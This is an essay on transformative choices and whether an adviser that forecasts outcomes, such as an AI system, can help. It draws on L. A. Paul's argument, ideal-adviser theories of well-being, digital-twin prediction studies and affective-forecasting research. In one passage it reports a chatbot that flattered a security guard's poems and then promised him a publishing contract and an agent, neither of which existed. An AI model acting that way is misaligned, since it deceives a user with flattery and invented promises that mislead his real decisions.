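# Transformative choices proposed by an adviser who can foresee the outcome

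## What is a transformative choice, and what does a forecasting adviser add?

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes what she cares about most. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the phrase this meaning in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) includes going to college, having a child, joining the military and emigrating among its examples. A transformative choice is a decision about whether to have such an experience. People usually make these decisions by picturing the life ahead and asking whether they want it, but Paul claims that this method fails for transformative choices.

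Philosophers have argued over that claim ever since, mostly with a chooser in mind who decides alone or has only her friends' word to go on. The problem changes if an adviser can predict how she would turn out and recommends the new life because of that prediction. The adviser could be a doctor, an old friend or an AI system, and researchers are already trying out artificial ones. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) had people talk with photorealistic, aged avatars of themselves as they might be after each option in a major life decision.

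### Durian and parenthood

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and nobody can learn this any other way. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) gives the example of a breakfast menu in Thailand. The traveller can have ripe pineapple, which she knows and likes, or ripe durian, which she has never eaten. Other people describe durian vividly and mostly as disgusting, but some call it the king of fruits. Even chefs disagree, so she can't rely on expert tasters. She cannot pick the taste she prefers, because she has no preference yet between a taste she knows and one she doesn't.

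The durian example builds on an older thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room learns everything science could teach about colour, and still learns something when she first sees red. Philosophers dispute what sort of knowledge she gains. Paul takes no side and relies only on the point that the scientist needed the experience to gain it.

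A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences, her values or her sense of who she is. Becoming a parent is the standard case. New parents often report that they care about different things, and some say they feel like different people. Paul picked parenthood because it is also epistemically transformative, since parents become attached to one particular child, who does not exist when they are deciding.

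The definition requires both a new kind of experience and a change in preferences because either one alone leaves the chooser a way to decide. A traveller who has never tasted durian can't know what it is like, but little is at stake. She can toss a coin, and if she hates it, her other preferences will stay the same. A change of preferences alone is more serious, but she may still be able to reason about it. For example, a woman considering a return to a trading floor may remember that working there made her hard and competitive. She may dread becoming that person again, but she can weigh that against the money. When both changes come together, the chooser can't know what the new life will be like, she will eventually judge it by different preferences, and often she can't go back.

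Whether an experience is transformative therefore depends on who is having it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling already has evidence of what parenthood is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answered that such a person may have gone through the transformation earlier. That seems fair, but it means that becoming a parent isn't transformative for anyone who turns out to have known what was coming, so the number of people it transforms may be a good deal smaller than the examples suggest.

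### The argument

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. On the standard account, a rational person takes the option with the highest expected value.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies this standard to a couple deciding whether to have a first child. She allows for rough estimates, since nobody calculates exactly. With the point about changing preferences included, her argument runs as follows.

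1. To choose rationally between options, a person must be able to give their outcomes values, at least approximate ones.
2. In a personal choice of this kind, the value that matters most depends on what it would be like for her to live the outcome. Paul calls this subjective value.
3. If the outcome is epistemically transformative, she cannot know beforehand what living it is like, and so she cannot give it a subjective value.
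4. The experience may also change the preferences by which she judges outcomes. She then has to ask which preferences should count, and she may not know what the later ones will be.

The first three steps are enough for Paul's conclusion that nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or refuse to, on the basis of what she thinks it will be like. The fourth step makes the choice more consequential and adds a separate difficulty, which would remain even if someone found a way around the third step.

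The conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Paul does not say that having children is irrational, or that remaining childless is. People once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm, and her argument leaves those reasons alone. Her target is the modern habit of deciding by imagined experience. (Her own proposal is to choose according to whether one wants to discover who one will become.)

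This goes beyond ordinary uncertainty, because the chooser lacks knowledge that even decision rules for very uncertain people can require. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She can apply it without knowing any probabilities, but she has to know how bad the worst outcome is. Dividing the future into "it's delicious" and "it's disgusting" doesn't help, because, as Paul points out, she would need to know how intense the delight or the disgust would be. A lucky guess isn't enough either, since someone might assign parenthood exactly the value she later finds in it and still have had no grounds for the number.

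Each part of this has its critics. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the debate, finds three assumptions underneath Paul's argument:

- Values and degrees of belief are real mental states, which people consult as they deliberate.
- A choice of this personal kind has to take subjective value into account.
- The chooser has to find that value by simulation, which means imagining the outcome for herself.

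Critics of the first assumption say that standard decision theory works from a person's current preferences and treats a transformative choice as another highly uncertain choice. Antti Kauppinen disputes the second, holding that a life choice should rest on something objectively valuable that fits a person's past efforts and commitments, whatever it feels like. The third, the requirement of simulation, has probably drawn the most criticism. Some philosophers think people imagine unfamiliar lives better than Paul allows, and others think a chooser can learn the value of an experience from people who have had it. This assumption looks like the weakest of the three, and a forecasting adviser relies on it most.

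### Mara

Suppose Mara is a contented accountant, and an AI system that knows a great deal about her tells her to retrain as a hospice nurse. It forecasts that if she retrains, in five years she would rate her life at 8 out of 10 with probability 0.8, and at 4 with probability 0.2. If she remains an accountant, it forecasts a rating of 6 with certainty. No real adviser could be certain of the 6, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple. Retraining has an expected rating of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, which is higher than 6.

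Assume the choice is transformative for her. She has never spent her workdays sitting with dying people and doesn't know what it is like. If she does it for five years, she will probably come to care about different things.

Paul's choosers do have people to ask. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul (2014) imagines someone who is offered the chance to become a vampire and whose friends, people much like her, have all accepted and love it. In the 2019 version, a friend who knows the chooser well is also sure that she will be happy. Paul thinks it suspect to rely on this testimony alone, since the friends now have vampires' preferences and may not be honest. Her more general point also covers honest testimony, such as what parents tell the childless. Other people can report what the experience was like for them, but that doesn't establish what it will be like for the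 person asking. Paul's choosers have no one who can reliably foresee how their own lives would go. Mara, by stipulation, has found such an adviser, though she can't foresee any of it herself.

Paul considers the possibility three times in the 2015 paper and sets it aside each time. In a footnote on Jackson's scientist, she grants that someone with a complete science might know which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause, but drops the idea because ordinary people have no access to such knowledge. Later she imagines a perfect physical duplicate of the chooser who has the child first and reports back. The duplicate could not convey what it was like, but could tell the chooser what values to assign, which would let her use decision theory after all. Paul dismisses this as science fiction, irrelevant to real couples. She then considers evidence tailored to the individual and answers that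 such research was at a very early stage. She also suspects that more of it would be of limited help, because a person can't know which group she will end up in without a kind of self-knowledge that she can't have beforehand.

That was reasonable for a paper about how couples actually decide, but the duplicate matters to the argument. The third step combines ignorance of what the new life is like with ignorance of how much one would value it, and Paul infers the second from the first. The duplicate separates the two, and so does Mara's adviser. If the forecast is good, Mara knows roughly how highly she would rate a nurse's life but has no idea what it is like to live one. Similarly, a traveller could learn from an excellent source that she would give durian an 8 and still be unable to imagine the taste.

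The forecast adds less than it may seem to. A rating on a ten-point scale may not capture everything Paul means by subjective value. The forecast also does not affect the fourth step, because the 8 is the rating Mara would give after five years of nursing had changed her criteria.

### What Mara has to settle

Mara might first ask whether to believe the forecast. A confident adviser can be wrong or make things up. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) retells the story of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over some months the chatbot went from praising the poems to promising a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and it named a place in his town where he could meet an agent and sign. Neither the agent nor the contract existed. An honest adviser can also mislead by putting someone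 in the wrong group. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that even if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a woman can't take 50 per cent as her own chance until she has ruled out belonging to some group with a different figure. The same doubt applies to Mara's 0.8.

Even if Mara believes the forecast, 7.2 against 6 doesn't obviously settle whether she should act on it. *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) contains the closest forerunner of her case. In it, a behavioural economist with a job offer could let a "benevolent AI" choose for her, using data on herself and on people like her. To show what might go wrong, Bloom and Paul imagine someone choosing between careers as a dentist and a pianist. As a dentist, she would report a happiness of +4. As a pianist, she would report +2 but insist that a life in music was far more satisfying. An adviser that maximises happiness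 would pick dentistry. Paul, more than Bloom, worries that the chooser can't tell whether this would satisfy her current preferences or merely replace them with others that are easier to satisfy. Mara's 8 might likewise reflect a better life by her current standards, or only a more generous rating by her future self.

It is also unclear whether the goal would be Mara's own, since she never wanted to be a nurse until a machine predicted that she would be glad she became one. Bloom and Paul distinguish autonomy from authenticity, which people conflate here. A choice is autonomous if the person makes it herself rather than handing it over, and authentic if she makes it with a real understanding of the options, which she gets by imagining herself into them. If Mara studies the forecast, sleeps on it and enrols, her choice is autonomous but, on this account, not authentic, because she has not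 imagined herself into the life she is choosing. Bloom thinks most people would be comfortable with that if they trusted the data and made the final decision themselves. Paul doubts it. Ji is closer to Paul, arguing that a system can estimate someone's chances of success on a path, but that no estimate settles what it will mean to become the person who has taken it.

Mara can answer these questions separately. She might believe every number in the forecast and reasonably stay an accountant, because she cares about the life she has and sees no reason to give it up to satisfy a future self with other concerns. She might retrain, with good reason, and still think of nursing as the machine's idea after five years. Or she might think the forecast worthless and go to work in the hospice anyway, because her father died in one.

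## What could an adviser know about the person you would become?

Mara's adviser claims to know how nursing would turn out for her, which could mean three things. The adviser might be able to predict what she would say and do, for example, that in five years she would rate her life at 8, turn down an offer from her old firm and volunteer for the Christmas shifts. It might know how she would experience those years. Or it might know that the life would be good for her. An old friend who says "you'd love it" is usually claiming all three, which is probably why people rarely separate them.

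The adviser can forecast an outcome without knowing what it is like to experience it, just as a colour-blind researcher can predict which paint customers will buy. A system could learn from thousands of career histories that people like Mara give high ratings after five years working in a hospice. It could be right about her too without knowing what it is like to sit at a patient's bedside.

Correctly predicting the 8 doesn't show that the life is good either. The work might be deeply worthwhile, or it might only have made her rate things more generously. She might also choose an 8 because she gave up a good salary and can't bear to think that was a mistake. The forecast is correct in all three cases, but they would give her very different reasons to retrain.

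An adviser can also have one of the other kinds of knowledge without the rest. A retired hospice nurse knows what the work was like for her but may have no idea whether Mara would last a month. A doctor can know that giving up drinking would be good for a patient without knowing whether he will manage it or what sobriety would feel like to him.

We can check a prediction about what Mara will say by waiting five years and asking her, but nobody has a comparable test for what her life is like for her or whether it is good. Even an excellent track record therefore shows only that the adviser can predict what people say and do.

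### An adviser who has lived both lives

Philosophers have tried to describe an adviser who knows all of it, mostly to define what is good for a person. John Stuart Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have had both. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says this test helped inspire a family of later theories. He says the root idea is that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that option is better for her.

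Mill's judges may be quite unlike the person who needs the advice, so later theories replace them with a better-informed version of that person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces the steps that led to these theories. On the simplest view, whatever someone desires is good for her, but she may desire a drug without knowing what it will do to her. The theory was therefore revised to count only what she would desire if she knew the facts. She would also need to know about the alternatives, be able to take the information in, and know how each option would affect her, which she might learn only by living it. By then the informed self has become a different sort of person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants a hard mathematical problem to work on, which would be no help to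 the labourer.

Peter Railton's answer, in 1986, was to ask the informed self for advice. Suppose a person, A, gains complete knowledge of himself and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and so becomes A+. A+ is then asked what "he would want his nonidealized self A to want" (quoted in Metapsychology's review of Railton's book *Facts, Values, and Norms*). This deals with the labourer, and with everyday cases too. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times. Her informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up, but would still advise her to do it.

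Loeb (1995) explains that the theory is attractive partly because it lets us criticise desires without claiming that some things are simply worth wanting. Many desires rest on beliefs, which can be mistaken.

On this model, Mara+ would be Mara after living through both careers, with all the facts and no errors of reasoning. Mara could learn far more from her than from a forecast. Connie Rosati and David Sobel argue that nobody could be in Mara+'s position.

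Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in every life a person might lead, including what each would be like to live. In his review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts comparing lives with comparing ice cream flavours. Liquorice is easy to compare with peach because eating it doesn't change anyone's tastes. It is harder to compare a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of not noticing them, because each life develops some sensibilities and destroys others, and a person needs the right sensibilities to appreciate each one. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled character with which to prefer one.

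Sobel made a similar case in 1994. According to a LessWrong article that crazy88 co-wrote, he starts from the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Mara+ lives the nurse's life first and remembers it. She then can't experience the accountant's life as Mara would, because Mara the accountant has never spent thirty years with the dying. Sobel therefore considers wiping Mara+'s memory before each life and restoring everything at the end. But she would then remember both lives from a point of view she had in neither, and may misjudge how they seemed at the time. He adds that the process might drive her mad. Even if it didn't, she might find ordinary Mara so limited that she thought Mara would be better off dead.

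A fully informed Mara of thirty might disagree with a fully informed Mara of sixty, so we also have to decide at what age to consult her. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying complaint that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, Mara may treasure her free evenings partly because she has so few.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that the adviser is impossible. He also notes that a theory could require less, for example that the person know everything she is capable of knowing. Other defenders appear in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of replies to Sobel. One of them, Anton Tupa, doubts that an adviser has to take up the point of view of a life to assess it. He thinks knowing facts about the life could be enough.

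A more useful reply, at least for Mara, distinguishes defining what is good for someone from estimating it. A definition has to be right in every case, but an estimate can be rough. Crazy88 and a co-author make this point about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and trade as a parliament, so that no single mind has to contain all the lives. They concede that each member could still misjudge the lives it hadn't lived. Gwern goes further and rejects Sobel's demand that the adviser never err, arguing that no adviser could meet it.

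This reply seems right, and it means that Mara's adviser can be useful without being Mara+. But the objection still applies when Mara compares the ratings. The 8 would come from Mara the nurse and the 6 from Mara the accountant, so comparing 7.2 with 6 assumes that both use the scale in the same way. Someone who had lived both lives could check, but Rosati and Sobel give good reasons to doubt that anyone could do that without distortion. So the adviser might predict both ratings perfectly and still not know which life is better.

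Rosati also objects that even if Mara+ existed, Mara might not care what Mara+ wants for her. If a person hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary version of her is obsessed with chocolate pie gives her no reason to order it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to the related complaint that the theory leaves no room for a person's ideals about who to be by counting those ideals among her motives. According to Shemmer, Rosati accepts that the informed self can have authority if she addresses the concerns that made the person seek advice.

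Shemmer asks what standard the informed self should use when she turns her own desires into advice. The theory can't simply require her to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting the other person's good, which the theory is meant to define. He proposes that she must be able to justify the advice, if not to the person she is advising, then to someone that person has good reason to trust. In his example, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. She now thinks her unconverted self should convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the unconverted self to do so, even knowing what the convert recommends. Mara may be in the same position. If the adviser can tell her only that she would be glad afterwards, it has reported her future self's enthusiasm without giving her a reason she could accept now.

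### Fifty per cent of whom?

Any real adviser has to rely largely on what happened to other people, and Moss doubts whether a group's figure applies to the individual. In her childbirth example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, 50 per cent of all women who give birth call the birth miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do.

Suppose there are 1,000 women and 250 of them decline the epidural. Then 25 of those 250 call the birth miraculous, and 475 of the other 750 (63 per cent) must also do so for the total to reach 500. The figure of 50 per cent is correct only for the group as a whole. A woman who plans to decline the epidural and relies on that figure will overestimate her chance fivefold.

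If a woman has no idea which group she is in, it seems reasonable for her to use the 50 per cent figure for betting. But she can ask herself whether she wants an epidural. A transformative choice, however, may depend on a trait that shows only afterwards. Some people might grow steadier around death and others might stop sleeping, and perhaps nothing in Mara's life so far has shown which kind of person she is.

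The adviser could look instead at people more like Mara, restricting the group to accountants, then to women among them, then to those in their forties who have lost a parent. Each restriction makes the group more similar to Mara but smaller. Twenty yes-or-no traits divide people into more than a million groups, so most of the groups would contain no accountant who had become a hospice nurse. The adviser therefore has to ignore some differences, and its figure of 0.8 depends on which ones it ignores.

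Most people who retrain as hospice nurses presumably wanted to, and many had thought about it for years, but Mara had never considered it until a machine suggested it. This difference seems especially important. If 80 per cent of those who chose the work unprompted flourish, that is rather weak evidence of how people who needed the suggestion would fare.

### How well can anyone predict an individual?

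Detailed data about a person may not be enough for an adviser to predict how that person's life will go. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a large test called the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at fifteen, including school grades and eviction, and the organisers scored them on families whose answers they had held back. The best models explained roughly 20 per cent of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5 per cent or less of the variation in the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

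A later project, life2vec, was more successful with an easier target. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues used Danish records covering about six million people to train a model on sequences of jobs, incomes and diagnoses, treated rather like words in a text. It predicted early death with a reported accuracy of about 78 per cent. That is impressive, but whether someone dies doesn't depend on how she has come to judge her life.

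For attitudes, the closest evidence comes from digital twins, which are language models given information about a real person to answer questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions so that researchers can build such twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies in which people from this group and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

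The researchers scored accuracy by how far each twin's answer was from the person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that is off by one point scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers. To see what the personal file contributed, they repeated the questions with twins given less information, and with random answers.

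| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. The hundreds of extra answers did not produce a statistically significant improvement over the accuracy the model could reach with age, sex, income and similar details.

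They did improve the correlation, but 0.197 is still low, since it means a twin's answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. If both sets of answers followed a bell curve, the twins would correctly pick the higher scorer of two people about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation could improve when the accuracy didn't, using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Given only their demographics, a model might predict 3 for both. Given the full files, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the two people are now in the right order. An adviser of this sort could tell which of two accountants would take to nursing better and still give both of them the wrong rating. Mara needs the rating to be about right. The twins' average error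 was about a quarter of the scale, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is larger than the 1.2-point gap between her 7.2 and 6.

Earlier tests had looked much better. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, the twins predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. The first tests of the Twin-2K-500 twins gave a similar figure, 88 per cent. But Peng and colleagues point out that those first tests did not compare the twins with models given only demographics, and that both projects used well-known questions that might have been in the models' training data. Park's team also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across the questions each person answered. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements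 nearly everybody agrees with, without any information about the individual.

Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, where the correlation was only 0.232. Later models might do better, but this suggests that a lack of general ability wasn't the main problem. Some questions were far more predictable than others. For the one about lack of control, the full files raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555.

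The twins' errors are discouraging for Mara. On average, their answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Their answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation was lower when a question asked for a positive or negative evaluation, and lower again when one answer was more socially desirable. "Are you glad you became a nurse?" asks for an evaluation and has a more socially desirable answer.

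The twins don't predict groups reliably either. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, so it estimates the human average about as well as the average answer of ten people would.

Mara's adviser has a harder task than these twins, which predicted what people think now from what the same people had said before. The adviser has to predict what Mara will think after five years of work that may change her values. Low accuracy on present attitudes doesn't prove that this is impossible, since a big change might push most people in the same direction. But then the adviser would be relying on knowledge of hospice nurses in general and would know very little about Mara.

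### A good record on other questions

An adviser's excellent record of forecasting elections, wars and oil prices is weaker evidence than it may seem that it can predict how Mara would feel about nursing. An election forecaster can test itself on hundreds of questions with public answers, often within months. Mara's forecast can't be checked for five years, and the check depends on her own judgment, by standards the job may have changed. Hearing the forecast may also affect how she feels. If she retrains, nobody will find out whether she would have rated her life as an accountant at 6.

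Polls provide evidence before an election because most voters already have views to report, but Mara has no views yet about life as a hospice nurse, and the work itself will form some of the values by which she will judge it.

Even a good record on career changes could mislead Mara. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it gives an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that 80 of every 100 accountants who retrain end up rating their lives at 8. An adviser that gives each of them an 80 per cent chance of that outcome is perfectly calibrated, even if all it knows about them is that they are accountants. To show that it knows something about Mara in particular, it would have to identify beforehand the 20 who will be disappointed.

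## Do other people's reports predict your satisfaction better than imagination?

Most of what Mara's adviser knows about hospice nursing comes from people who already do it, and Mara could ask one of them herself. Psychologists call predicting your own feelings from the report of someone who has had the experience "surrogation". People more often imagine the event for themselves. Paul objects to relying on imagination only in transformative choices, but psychologists have found that it misleads people about ordinary events too. If one stranger's report predicts Mara's satisfaction better than her imagination does, an adviser that has read thousands of reports could be worth hearing even if it knows little about her.

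### Why imagined feelings mislead

According to *Why the brain talks to itself* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2009), the brain simulates a future event, and the person uses the feeling this preview produces now to predict how the event will feel. The prediction will be wrong if the preview leaves out something important, or if the present feeling depends on something that will have changed by the time the event happens.

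People often overestimate how strongly an event will affect their feelings and for how long, an error called the impact bias. Ayton, Pott and Elwakili (2007), in *Affective forecasting*, asked driving-test candidates to predict how they would feel if they failed. Those who failed got over their disappointment sooner than they had expected. Candidates with more experience of failing predicted no better than the others.

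In another paper called *Affective forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give two causes. People concentrate on the event and underestimate how much the rest of their lives will occupy them. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what has happened, especially when it is bad. Wilson and Gilbert point out that someone deciding what to work for needs to predict how strong her feelings will be and how long they will last, as well as whether they will be good or bad. Mara may be right that patients' deaths will upset her and still be badly wrong about how much they will upset her in her third year.

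Some psychologists think the impact bias is partly an artefact of how the questions are asked. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people asked how they would feel if their candidate lost an election may answer about the loss. When researchers later ask how they feel in general, they answer about their whole lives, of which the election is a small part. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this in their 2013 paper *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*. Whoever is right, "how would you feel about the job?" and "how would you rate your life?" are different questions, and Mara's adviser has answered only the second.

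People also neglect adaptation, the way feelings fade as they get used to a change. Healthy people expect that they would be much less happy with a chronic illness than patients say they are. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes how Peter Ubel and colleagues tried to correct this error. Exercises to stop people focusing only on the illness had little effect, but exercises that drew their attention to adaptation reduced the error.

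A third error is to project present tastes onto the future. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked some people what they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and the average was $129. They asked others what they would pay now to see their favourite band from ten years earlier, and the average was only $80. People seem to know that their tastes have changed but expect them not to change from now on. This error is probably the most serious one in a transformative choice, because the chooser's tastes will change.

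### The speed dates

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) ran two experiments to test whether people predict their feelings better from someone else's report than from imagination. In the first, female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date on a scale from 1 to 100. Some had the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his age, height and favourite film. Others had only the enjoyment rating that another woman had given after her own date with him. After making her prediction, each woman also received the other kind of information, so everyone went into the date knowing the same things.

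The women who predicted from another woman's rating made errors 49 per cent smaller than those who predicted from the profile, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009).

The sample was small, with 25 women according to the paper's abstract and 33 according to both National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* and Time. The study had eight men, so perhaps the abstract leaves out the first woman to meet each man because she only supplied a rating for the others.

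In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, believing that a peer would use it to classify their personality as type A, B or C. The description of type A was flattering, B's was neutral and C's was unpleasant. C's included the claim that such people's partners usually leave them for someone more suitable. Half of the students read all three descriptions and predicted how they would feel about each verdict. The other half made their prediction knowing only how one earlier student had felt about being a C. All the students were then told they were type C. The prediction errors of the second group were 63 per cent smaller than those of the first.

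Most people didn't believe this would work, even after trying it. Of the women in the first experiment, 75 per cent thought the profile would have given them a better prediction of the date they had just had, and 84 per cent thought it would for a date with a different man. The researchers described the second experiment to 63 other students, who also expected the descriptions to be more useful by a wide margin.

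One doubt about the accuracy result is that every woman heard another woman's rating before she gave her own, which may have swayed her. If hearing that a man is fun makes him seem more fun, the later ratings will move towards the earlier one, and predictions based on the earlier one will be more accurate than they would have been without that influence. Both groups had the same information by the time of the date, but that doesn't remove the problem. The influence would draw everyone's experience towards the report, and only one group had based its predictions on the report. A cleaner test would compare the first woman's rating with those of later women who never heard it.

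### When a stranger is a good guide

Gilbert and colleagues think surrogation works because people's feelings differ less than they suppose. Almost everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. In a passage that Bownds (2009) quotes on his blog, they say a report should predict better than imagination when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse when the opposite is true. They add that nobody knows which situation is more typical of everyday life.

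Suppose people's ratings of an experience have a standard deviation of σ. If someone predicts her own rating by copying a randomly chosen stranger's, her average squared error will be 2σ², because both ratings may be far from the mean. If she uses the average of a very large group instead, the error falls to σ², because only her own rating may be far from the mean. If she copies one person whose ratings correlate with hers at r, the error is 2σ²(1 − r). Copying a friend with an r of 0.5 is therefore as accurate as using the average of a very large group of strangers.

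Suppose that Mara's 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of retrained accountants who rate their lives at 8 and at 4. If she asks one of these nurses and expects the same rating for herself, she will be exactly right 68 per cent of the time and off by 4 points the other 32 per cent. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 2.3 points. If she predicts the average rating of 7.2 instead, her typical error is 1.6 points. One nurse's report therefore predicts her satisfaction better than her imagination does only if her imagination is typically off by more than 2.3 points, while an accurate average predicts it better if her imagination is typically off by more than 1.6. This favours consulting an adviser who has many reports over asking one nurse.

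A report can also include things that the listener would forget to imagine. Walsh and Ayton describe an experiment in which participants won a prize and then had to do a tedious task. Other people, who knew that they would get both, predicted their feelings poorly when they knew what the prize was, but well when they knew only how an earlier participant had felt. Apparently those who knew the prize imagined it and overlooked the tedium. Mara might similarly picture the bedside and forget the paperwork, but a nurse's rating of her own life would reflect both.

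Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports Gilbert's bolder prediction that if two random people ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. That may be true, but it helps less than it seems to, because both lists could rank lunch above a broken leg and still put accountancy and nursing in opposite orders. People rarely need advice on such obvious comparisons. They agonise over options that sensible people rank differently, and a random stranger is least reliable on those.

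### When people know more than the report

The women who had only a number to go on were in an unusual position. Outside a laboratory, people who hear how others liked something usually know what it was, as Mara knows what a hospice is.

Walsh and Ayton tested how people predict their happiness when they have both kinds of information. They asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine learning that they had an illness and to predict how happy they would be after a year with it, on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten real patients with kidney disease had rated their happiness at 6.5 on average.

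| What people knew | Average prediction for themselves |
|---|---|
| Only that ten patients averaged 6.5 | 5.69 |
| The patients' average and a description of kidney disease | 4.36 |
| Only the description | 3.83 |

The report helped, but the description undid most of the benefit. Even people who knew nothing about the illness predicted that they would be less happy than the patients.

To find out why people discounted the report, the researchers invented an illness called piciloma, so that nobody could have preconceptions about it. People still discounted the report. Raising the number of patients from 10 to 1,000 made no difference. The researchers also made up a gloomy report with an average of 2.5, and this time people predicted that they would be happier than the patients. People adjusted low reports upwards and high ones downwards, so pessimism about illness can't be the whole explanation.

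Some adjustment makes sense with ten patients, who may not be typical. It is harder to defend with 1,000 patients, because people can't all be right to expect less happiness than average. However, none of the participants developed the illness, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that the patients' average was the correct answer. Their results are therefore better evidence of how people use reports than of how accurate the reports are.

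If Mara behaves like these participants, she will give the forecast less weight once she pictures the night shifts. Her adviser might improve her predictions by telling her less about the job.

### From five minutes to five years

The women rated their five-minute speed dates straight afterwards, and a disappointing date presumably didn't change their ideas about what makes a good evening. The report also came from another student at the same university. But hospice nursing lasts for years and may change the standards by which Mara judges it, and the nurses she could ask may have been quite unlike her before they became nurses.

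Gilbert noticed the difficulty himself when talking to Time about whether other people could choose someone's spouse. He suggested that the best guide would be a person who had already been married to the same partner. Then he objected that this leaves no room for changes in character, because he is quite different with his present wife than he was with his first. He took the objection back, saying that he was almost certainly falling for the biases he studies, but it seems better than his retraction. People may overestimate how special they are, but a marriage depends on both partners far more than a five-minute date does.

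Reports can also mislead when they come only from people who are easy to reach. If Mara visits a hospice and asks the nurses how they like it, she won't meet those who left after six months. Trying to find them may be one of the more useful things an adviser with employment records could do.

Surrogation has an advantage in transformative choices. Mara imagines nursing with an accountant's preferences, whereas someone who has nursed for five years judges it with preferences closer to those Mara would have by then. The nurse's standards are therefore more relevant for predicting Mara's later rating. Like the duplicate in Paul's thought experiment, the nurse can also give Mara a rating without conveying what the work is like.

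### Whose taste to follow

In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Gilbert's team says that friends' reports turned out to be no more useful than strangers'. The team had expected them to be more useful, since friends tend to have similar tastes, and people believed they would be. The team also says it replicated its earlier results in Korea. The finding about friends makes sense for events that please or annoy nearly everyone to the same degree, but it is weaker evidence about matters on which people disagree.

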